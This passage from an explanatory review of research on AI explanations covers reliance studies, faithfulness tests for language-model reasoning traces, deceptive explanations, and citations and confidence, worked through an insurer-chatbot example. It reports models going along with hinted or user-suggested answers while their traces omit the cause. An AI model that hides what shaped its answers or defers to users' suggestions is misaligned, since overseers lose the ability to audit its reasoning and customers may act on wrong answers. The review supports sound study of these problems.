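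Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting a recommendation. He therefore proposes evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, recommends it for similar settings.

The first controlled test was encouraging. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from the "weight of evidence" method mentioned earlier. For a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x*:

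weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

If 60% of expensive houses are new but only 20% of other houses are, expensive houses are three times as likely to be new. The logarithm of 3 is positive, so newness counts as evidence for a high price. If the percentages were reversed, newness would count as evidence against a high price.

The AI was right about six of the 12 houses:

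| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence about all three prices, with no prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw evidence about every price took no longer than the others, and they did best on a score that combined accuracy with confidence. But the AI was wrong half the time, so any design that made people follow it less would look better than it would with a more accurate AI. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, people would make more reliance mistakes with the evidence than with the prediction once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time.

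The evidence could also mislead people directly. For one expensive house, it pointed firmly to a medium price, and everyone followed it.

Later tests are less favourable. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

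Benk and Miller argue that accuracy hides a change in how people decide. They measured people's ability to tell the two cases apart, and separately how much evidence people needed before saying yes. Let *H* be how often someone says yes when the theme is present, *F* how often they say yes when it is absent, and *Z* a function that converts each rate to a position on a bell curve:

sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

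threshold = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Someone with rates of 69% and 31% has a sensitivity of about 1 and a threshold of 0. Someone with rates of 50% and 16% is equally sensitive but has a threshold of about 0.5, which means they need more evidence to say yes.

All the designs that included a recommendation lowered people's thresholds, while evidence alone did not change them significantly. People who knew more about such puzzles were more sensitive but had similar thresholds to other people. In a criminal investigation, a lower threshold could mean more false accusations. But people without AI had a strict threshold and so tended to miss themes that were there. Whether lowering it does harm depends on whether false alarms or misses are worse.

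Withholding the recommendation can also deprive people of good advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 emergency, surgical and critical-care clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children, with limited time to decide whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A display that organised the patient's information did not significantly improve their decisions over no AI. When the same display ended with a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those with no AI, a significant improvement.

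But the difference between the two displays was not significant, and the recommendations may not account for all of the improvement. In those cases, the answers clinicians settled on before any recommendation could appear were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% when they had only the information. Still, one doctor said that a conflicting recommendation "forces me to stop and think", even when it was wrong. Because most clinicians had already reached a view, the recommendation itself worked as a forcing step.

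A compromise is to show several candidate answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's first choice was right, and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong. People who solved parts of the problem without seeing an AI answer scored 25.1 points lower than the top-two group on the questions the AI got right. Showing two answers seems to let people benefit from good advice without reliably helping them notice when the advice is wrong.

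### Friction on a language model's advice

The same trade-off appears when the advice comes from a language model. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two law-school logic questions and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice came in four versions:

- plain advice, with an answer and an argument for it
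- the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information"
- the same advice with the words the model was less sure of highlighted in red or pink
- an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| Version | Followed right advice | Did not follow wrong advice |
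|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implied answers made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. They also seem to have made people follow less of the right advice, though those drops were not significant. The drop was clearer with the jars, where implied answers reduced how often people followed helpful advice from 91% to 67% when Bo and colleagues counted any movement towards the advice as following it. People had to finish the calculation themselves, and many apparently decided it wasn't worth the effort.

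Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow both equally often. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62, and only on the logic questions. None of the versions significantly changed people's final accuracy on either task.

This result does not establish that a disclaimer is enough. It only just reached significance (*p* = .04), was one of many comparisons and did not recur with the jars. Each person saw the disclaimer only a few times in about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a permanent warning. Everyone also answered first, which is itself a forcing step, so the study shows what each version adds to that step.

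People also couldn't tell when they had relied on the advice badly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. A design team therefore can't count on users to notice when they need to check more carefully.

### Deciding where to add friction

Friction catches some wrong answers, loses some right ones and takes time. For each type of answer, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the extra share of wrong answers that people catch because of the friction, and *d* the extra share of right answers that they reject. Let *L* be the cost of letting a wrong answer through, *M* the cost of rejecting a right one and *T* the cost of the extra time. Friction is worth adding when:

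(1 − *a*) × *c* × *L* > *a* × *d* × *M* + *T*

Suppose the insurer's staff use its chatbot to draft 1,000 replies to customers a day. Most are routine, but a few tell customers whether the insurer will pay for expensive treatment. The figures below are invented, except for *c* (20 percentage points) and *d* (7 percentage points), which are roughly the differences Le and colleagues found between showing a prediction and showing evidence about every price.

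| | Routine reply | Costly reply |
|---|---|---|
| Example | How do I download a claim form? | Will you pay for my knee operation? |
| Replies a day | 950 | 50 |
| AI's accuracy | 98% | 90% |
| Cost of sending a wrong reply | £5 | £2,000 |
| Cost of rejecting a right draft | £2 | £10 |
| Cost of the extra time | £0.25 | £1 |
| Expected benefit of friction, per reply | £0.02 | £40 |
| Expected cost of friction, per reply | £0.39 | £1.63 |

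The insurer should add friction only to replies where a mistake would be expensive, and leave routine replies as they are. Friction on the expensive replies is worthwhile if a wrong one costs more than about £82, so the decision holds even if the insurer's estimate of that cost is far off. Adding 30 seconds to every routine reply would take nearly eight hours of staff time a day. Staff would also go through 19 unnecessary checks for each useful one, which would be likely to teach them to click without reading.

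The team should sort replies by what happens if they are wrong, using simple rules such as the price of the treatment or whether the reply refuses a claim. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only when a model predicts that it will help, based partly on the AI's uncertainty. That prediction could add replies to the list of those to check, but it shouldn't remove any, because the chatbot may be confident and wrong about an operation. The rules will miss some replies where an error would be serious, so staff could also check a random 2% of the routine ones, or 19 a day.

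For a costly reply, the staff member could read the relevant clause and its exclusions and choose "covered", "not covered" or "unsure" before seeing the draft. If the draft disagrees, or the person is unsure, the case goes to a specialist. The referral matters because the calculation holds only if someone who rejects a wrong draft ends up with the right answer. For a long letter without a simple yes-or-no answer, the interface could prompt the staff member to identify what the draft assumes about the customer. They might then notice the assumption that the knee injury began after the policy did. Ghosh and colleagues' results give no reason to use both methods at once.

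Some high-stakes replies are too urgent to delay. If a customer calls from a hospital abroad, the draft should appear immediately and a specialist should review it right after. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own answer. An extra checking step is also little use to a new employee who can't yet interpret a policy, so those cases should go directly to a specialist.

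The values of *c* and *d* come from people judging house prices, so the insurer should replace them with its own. To measure them, it should add the checking step to a random half of costly replies and count both the errors staff catch and the correct drafts they reject. It should keep counting after the trial. If staff start choosing "covered" within two seconds of opening a case, they have stopped reading the clause, and the step is taking up time without catching errors.

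## Using explanations and reasoning traces that a language model writes

People can easily mistake a language model's argument that an answer is right for an account of how the model reached it. Suppose a customer asks an insurer's chatbot, "My doctor says my policy covers my knee operation. Does it?" The chatbot says yes and quotes a clause about operations. The clause may be a good reason to believe the answer, but the model may have said yes only because the customer's message suggested that answer. It might have said no to a customer with the same policy who didn't mention a doctor.

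The customer mainly needs the argument for the chatbot's answer, as Fok and Weld argued about individual decisions. The chatbot's developers need the account of how the model reached that answer, because a model that goes along with customers' suggestions will eventually go along with a false one.

People may read either a rationale or a reasoning trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. There is more reason to read the trace this way, because a model usually writes a rationale after its answer but uses the trace as part of the input when generating the answer. The customer's question, which includes the doctor's opinion, is also part of that input, so the opinion can affect the answer even if the trace never mentions it.

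### Planting a hint

To find out whether traces leave out causes, researchers need to know a cause in advance, so they plant one. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to write more faithful traces, tests them in four steps:

1. Ask the model some questions and keep the ones it answers correctly.
2. Ask those questions again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Count the questions on which the model switches to that wrong answer.
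4. Count how many of the traces for those questions acknowledge that the hint influenced the answer.

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 40 of its traces, it scores 40%. Questions on which the hint made no difference don't count, since a faithful trace doesn't need to mention something that had no effect. The questions are open-ended because a model could pick the hinted option on a multiple-choice test by chance. A second language model judges whether each trace acknowledges the hint.

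The test can show that a trace left something out, but not that it is complete, because a model might report every planted hint and still omit something else that shaped its answer. The results can also depend on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1's traces acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, a test that uses only harmful hints will make their traces look more faithful than they usually are.

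### What the tests have found

Young also describes two early studies, both from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after half of its reasoning is deleted, the answer probably didn't depend on that half. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

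In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to questions for two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not necessarily a complete one.

Young used the same six kinds of hint with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of traces that acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. For hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user, like the doctor's opinion in the insurer's example, the share was 53.9%. A model's training method predicted how often its traces acknowledged hints better than its size did.

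The studies scored different models in different ways, so these figures aren't evidence that traces became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. When Young applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the highest and lowest results differed by 12.9 percentage points. But the differences between models were much larger when Young scored all 12 by one method, so a team can't assume that a result for one model applies to the model it uses.

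Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of the final answers that users receive. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper about this gap, distinguishes such keyword matches from faithfulness. A trace can mention that the doctor thinks the operation is covered without saying that this opinion determined the answer. Still, a developer who reads only the chatbot's replies will miss evidence that often appears in the traces.

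Some evidence is more favourable to traces. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task, as it might for a long calculation, but it also cites work showing that models can keep generating reasoning long after their answer is fixed. A trace is therefore probably a better record of a difficult calculation than of a quick judgement about whether a clause applies.

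*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examined whether the steps in a trace are correct, using small models trained on school maths problems for which a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid traces. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems still answered 82% of problems of familiar types correctly, without ever producing a valid trace. These models were about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. But the results show that a mistake in a trace doesn't prove that the answer is wrong.

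### Exam answers with five kinds of support

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati) tested how a language model's explanations and reasoning traces affect people who can't easily check an answer themselves. High-school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

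There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer, and the others also saw the full trace, a summary of it, a rationale arguing for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The researchers report how many right answers people accepted (recall, *R*), how many of the accepted answers were right (precision) and how many judgements were correct overall (accuracy, *A*). Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The share of wrong answers accepted, *W*, is therefore:

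*W* = 1 + *R* − 2*A*

For the group that saw only the answer, this gives 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533, or about 53%.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers (calculated) | Overall accuracy | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
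| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The paper also reports the acceptance of wrong answers directly, and those figures are within about one percentage point of the calculated ones.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, or one minus precision. By this measure, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, although the researchers conclude that traces and one-sided rationales increased it.

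The two measures differ because false trust also depends on how many right answers people accept. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, people with no explanation would accept about 61 of the right ones and 53 of the wrong ones, so nearly 47% of the answers they accepted would be wrong. With the full trace, they would accept 76 and 55, and that percentage would fall to 42% even though they accepted slightly more wrong answers. A team that wants to know whether explanations help people catch errors should look at the share of wrong answers that people accept.

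On that measure, the trace made almost no difference. It mainly led people to accept more right answers, but it did not help them reject wrong ones. Arguments for and against were the only kind of support that noticeably improved both rates.

This ranking is uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. If every judgement is treated as independent, the margin of error for the difference between any two groups is roughly 14 percentage points. The group that saw arguments on both sides and the group that saw no explanation differed by about six points, and the main text reports no significance tests. The gap between 53% and 58% is also too small to show that one-sided rationales made people worse at rejecting wrong answers.

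People's ratings show that they easily mistake an argument that an answer is right for an account of how the AI reached it. Participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided rationales, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the traces that DeepSeek-R1 had generated while working out its answers. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Perhaps confused traces more often led to wrong answers, in which case the confusion was a useful warning.

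### Flaws that people miss

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which errors people notice in a chain of reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one everyday moral scenario with a picture, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and edited the rest to introduce a single type of error. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

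| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement, out of 7 | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 60% of people missed an omission even though the researchers asked them directly about errors. In ordinary use, when nobody asks, people would probably miss more. Omissions were also the most common error in the reasoning the researchers examined from six real models. The insurer's staff would therefore probably notice if a draft contradicts itself, but they could easily overlook that it never considers the exclusions.

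Tone also affected whether people reported errors. Words such as "definitely" and "obvious" reduced the odds of a report by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but agreement and trust barely changed.

Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning, and suggest that agreement makes people less critical. Causation could partly run the other way, because someone who spots a contradiction has a reason to disagree. The experiment supports this explanation, since planted contradictions and invented details lowered agreement.

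### Persuasive and deceptive rationales

Even if a confident tone makes errors harder to notice, asking the model for neutral explanations may not be enough to fix the problem, according to Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. In their study, 320 people each made 20 decisions, either about whether a student would pass a class or about whether a person earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o's predictions were right for roughly two thirds of the students and three quarters of the incomes. People saw a prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, and learned after each decision whether they had been right.

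Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected people to follow the AI more, and decide less accurately, as the rationales became more persuasive. Compared with the prediction alone, the neutral rationales increased reliance most clearly (*p* = .03). The extremely persuasive rationales had a weaker effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. They also made people slower to decide.

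A further, unplanned analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance came from cases in which the AI was wrong. The result needs to be replicated, but it fits the verification account, because no one can confirm that a student will pass from an argument about study time and absences, whereas readers of Cohen and colleagues' law-school rationales could check them against the text.

A wrong rationale can also do more harm than a wrong answer alone. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after feedback from an AI. Some people saw only a label, such as "This is false", and others saw the label with an explanation. GPT-3 had written the explanations by completing sentences that began "This is true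 because" or "This is false because", whether or not the label was correct.

| Headline | Effect of a wrong label | Further effect of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False | Belief rose by 0.71 points | Rose by another 0.32 points |
| True | Belief fell by 1.72 points | Fell by another 0.72 points |

The deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than the honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty or emotional content may explain this, but the limits of the rating scale may be a simpler explanation. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

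Explanations were less convincing when their logic did not support their conclusion, so people gave the logic some weight. But people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better at resisting the deceptive explanations. The researchers selected the best of GPT-3's output, so the results apply to well-written deceptions, not typical errors. Current models write fluently enough that their ordinary mistakes may be just as convincing.

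### What companies show users

Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of their models' traces, while DeepSeek-R1 provides the full text. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models produce a readable commentary that is distinct from the underlying trace. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also show only the answer, as the insurer might.

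One reason not to show a whole reasoning trace is its length. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small DeepSeek model whose traces averaged over 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on maths questions. Few customers asking about physiotherapy would read that much.

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it said it had decided to hide the reasoning traces after considering user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces. Monitoring works best if a company hasn't trained the model to make its traces look acceptable, but such traces may contain text that the company would not want customers to see.

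Summaries solve the problem of length, but they can leave out things that the full trace includes. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a summary accepted fewer right answers and rejected only slightly more wrong ones than people who saw the full trace. GPT-4o-mini wrote those summaries, so a company's own might do better. Young compared traces only with final answers, so the study doesn't show how often a summary would keep a mention of the doctor's opinion.

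### Making traces easier to read

A designer can reorganise a trace instead of shortening it. ReTrace uses a second language model to divide a trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. People see a summary of each phase and can click through to the original text. One version arranges the phases as blocks and another as a timeline.

Eighteen people used both versions and the plain text, with a different problem for each. They described the model's strategy better with either version (median score 1.5 out of 2) than with the plain text (median 1). They also reported a significantly lower workload with the blocks. One participant called the plain trace "a book without chapters". People were much better at estimating how much of the trace the model had spent checking its work when they used the new versions, but those versions showed them that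 figure.

Participants did not get better at judging whether the answer was correct. Of 18 people, 17 judged correctly with the plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement. One asked how many hair clips someone had sold in two months, given 48 in the first and half as many in the second. Felder and colleagues show that the displays can improve comprehension, but their experiment could not have detected a useful improvement in judgement.

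*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a reasoning trace in which each step is self-contained. Users can highlight the earlier steps that a step depends on, correct a mistake and have the model continue from the correction. People rated this design more useful and easier to use than an ordinary trace.

Such ratings can be misleading. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats, planted errors in some of the traces and asked 50 people to find them:

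| Format | People who preferred it | Located the planted error | Saw an error in a correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| The most common of several chains of reasoning | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
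| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |

People slightly preferred reasoning that began with a plan, but they were much better at finding errors in plain steps. A plan may lead people to check whether the approach makes sense instead of checking the arithmetic. The percentages rest on few judgements. The 19.2% false-alarm rate, for example, appears to be five out of 26. The formats also differed in length and wording, and Lim and colleagues used only problems that the model had solved correctly in every format. The study therefore measures whether people can find a faulty step rather than whether they can recognise a wrong answer.

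### Deciding what to show

A trace is most useful to people who have to fix or audit the system. The insurer's developers should be able to read the full trace, because it may mention a doctor's opinion that the reply leaves out. But they should not rely on it to reveal every such influence. They could also change one detail at a time, as with the clinic's chatbot, by asking 200 questions with and without "My doctor says it's covered" and counting how often the answer changes.

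Customers and staff will benefit from seeing the steps when they can check each one. Suppose an operation costs £4,000, the customer pays the first £250 and the policy covers 80% of the rest. The chatbot could show that £4,000 − £250 = £3,750, and that 80% of £3,750 is £3,000. Anyone can follow these steps, and Lim and colleagues' results suggest leaving them plain. If the answer depends on how to interpret a clause, showing the clause and its exclusions will be more useful than showing a long trace about them.

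Whatever the interface shows needs a label that doesn't promise too much:

| Text | Label to avoid | Better label |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How I reached this answer | Reasons this answer may be right |
| Full trace | What the AI was thinking | Text the AI generated before answering. It may leave out things that affected the answer. |
| Summary of a trace | The AI's reasoning | An AI-written summary of text generated before the answer |

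These labels are suggestions that a team would need to test. They are more accurate, but they may not make anyone check the answer, and people may stop noticing them, as Bo and colleagues expect will happen with permanent warnings.

Showing people arguments for and against an answer suits decisions where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was right only half the time, people judged answers as accurately with these arguments as with the full trace. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would judge about 73% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the arguments. The arguments would then be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer cost more than about nine times as much as rejecting a right one. In the earlier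 insurer example, these costs were £2,000 and £10 for costly replies, which meet that condition, and £5 and £2 for routine replies, which do not.

Readers also need to know enough to weigh the arguments. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given time, 64.0% of judgements were correct with both sides and 47.4% with only the answer. Among people who said they already knew the solution, 61.5% were correct with both sides and 80.0% with only the answer. These subgroups are small, but the results suggest offering both sides to staff who know the policies reasonably well and letting specialists skip the arguments.

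A model can argue fluently for a wrong answer or against a right one, so each point should refer to something the reader can look up. For the knee operation, the interface could cite the clause that covers surgery as evidence for coverage. As evidence against, it could cite the exclusion for earlier injuries and the line in the customer's message that mentions knee pain from before the policy began. The interface should leave out any objection for which the model can't cite anything.

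## Showing sources and confidence

A chatbot can help people decide whether to believe an answer by linking to its sources or showing how likely the answer is to be right. The end users in the surveys and interviews described earlier asked for both. A link only helps someone who opens it and finds a page that supports the answer. A confidence score is quick to read, but people have to take the number on trust.

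### Sources, explanations and twelve hard questions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested sources and explanations in one experiment. They gave each of 308 people eight yes-or-no questions from a set of 12, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional language model called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with a paragraph of supporting facts, with three links, or with both. People could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

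| What came with the AI's answer | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one. Explanations made people accept more of Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though more than two thirds of people who saw sources with a wrong answer still accepted it.

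People's ratings of the explanations did not show which answers were wrong. When Theta gave an explanation without sources, people rated how well it justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong. Explanations and sources also made people less curious. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask if it had given neither, compared with 25.6% if it had given both.

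Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. But the result is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that people notice contradictions more often than omissions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions.

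### When an explanation is worth adding

Most companies wouldn't release a chatbot that is wrong half the time. To estimate what would happen with a better one, we can weight each pair of results by how often the AI is right, using the formula for joint accuracy from the first section:

| What comes with the answer | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
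|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 55.9% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 63.0% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 52.6% | 63.0% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 51.5% | 65.7% | 74.2% |

An explanation alone gives people 4.8 points more than sources alone when the AI is right, and 14.6 points less when it is wrong. The explanation therefore does better overall if the AI's accuracy, *a*, is above about 75%, where 4.8 × *a* is larger than 14.6 × (1 − *a*). A team will rarely have to choose between them, because people who had both did better than people who had only an explanation, whether the AI was right or wrong.

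Adding an explanation to sources gains 6.5 points when the AI is right and loses 8.7 when it is wrong, so it helps on balance if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

These thresholds illustrate the trade-off and are not a forecast for any product. The researchers tried 32 questions on 50 people and kept 12 that fewer than half had answered correctly, so people's hunches on these questions tended to be wrong. With no explanation or sources, people agreed with 78.2% of Theta's wrong answers but only 67.2% of its right ones. On ordinary questions, they would probably catch more mistakes. They would probably also accept more answers from an AI they knew to be right 90% of the time, whereas the table assumes they would behave as they did with Theta. Each percentage also comes from 308 answers, so the difference between any two has a margin of error of about seven points, and the true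 thresholds could be far from 57% and 75%.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer costs *L* and rejecting a right one costs *M*, adding an explanation to sources pays when:

*a* × 6.5 × *M* > (1 − *a*) × 8.7 × *L*

For the insurer's routine replies, where the invented costs were £5 and £2, the threshold rises from 57% to 77%. The chatbot gets 98% of these right, so its drafts can include both. For costly replies, where the invented costs were £2,000 and £10, the threshold is 99.6%, but the chatbot is right only 90% of the time. On these numbers, staff should see the clause and its exclusions without a paragraph arguing for the answer.

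### Getting people to open a source

Of the 308 people in the experiment, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one on every question that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. Those who opened a source also took about twice as long to answer. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Even they accepted most of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were generally accurate.

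People say they check sources more often than they do. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave people answers to medical questions from a fictional AI search engine. Depending on the group, people said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on reading the linked sources, but they had clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources, and one took an answer as right if "the link title gave the same answer". In *When Should I Trust This?*, a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), 94.7% said they verified answers sometimes but not always. A team that wants to know whether its users check sources should count clicks.

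It could also save people from having to click through to the source. The same researchers interviewed eight chatbot users, who tended to prefer sources that unfolded beneath the answer to ones that opened in a pop-up. They also liked seeing an excerpt from the source because it made checking easier. One said they probably wouldn't check a source when in a rush.

An experiment on fact-checking supports making evidence easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked people without expertise to judge claims and an AI's verdicts on them, with easy access to the underlying evidence. The researchers varied the type of explanation, how certain the AI was and whether it was right. People relied on the evidence in all these conditions. They used it less when they had a written explanation, but turned to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

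A wrong answer can still mislead people if its explanation looks fine. People also tried to judge each source's reliability, even though the researchers had deliberately left out the sources' names, so each excerpt should appear with its publisher's name.

A button can prompt people to check what a chatbot tells them. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found it more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

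Some people also saw a small warning icon, an optional button for checking whether evidence backed the answer, or a button they had to click before continuing. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it, but they may have been more doubtful to begin with. Because the chatbot was always wrong, the experiment can't show whether checking would also have made people doubt right answers.

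### Whether the source supports the claim

Sources helped in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment partly because they were good. The researchers took them from the AI search engine Perplexity in the summer of 2024 and found that all of them were real and relevant. ChatGPT had supplied none for the same questions, even with web browsing switched on. In a smaller study, some of the 16 people who used ChatGPT while thinking aloud came across broken links and pages without the relevant information.

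Kim, Vaughan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that popular AI search engines often made statements their sources did not support, and that ChatGPT had invented medical references. Warren, Eser and colleagues still list both problems in October 2026, but they too rely on earlier work. None of these studies measured how often a current chatbot's sources support its claims. An old rate would be a poor guide to a new product because the model and the search system both change, so a team has to measure the rate for its own product.

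The insurer could take 200 statements from its chatbot's answers and have staff who know the policies read the clause cited for each. If the cited clauses fully support 190 of the statements, the support rate is 95%, with a margin of error of about three points. Staff should also count statements that have no citation, because the chatbot could otherwise score well by citing only what is easy to support. They should record separately whether each answer is correct, since an exclusion elsewhere in the policy can override the cited clause.

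Software can do part of this for every answer by confirming that the quoted words appear in the policy. That check would catch an invented clause but not an exclusion the answer left out.

### Where a confidence score comes from

Developers have three main ways to get a confidence score from a language model.

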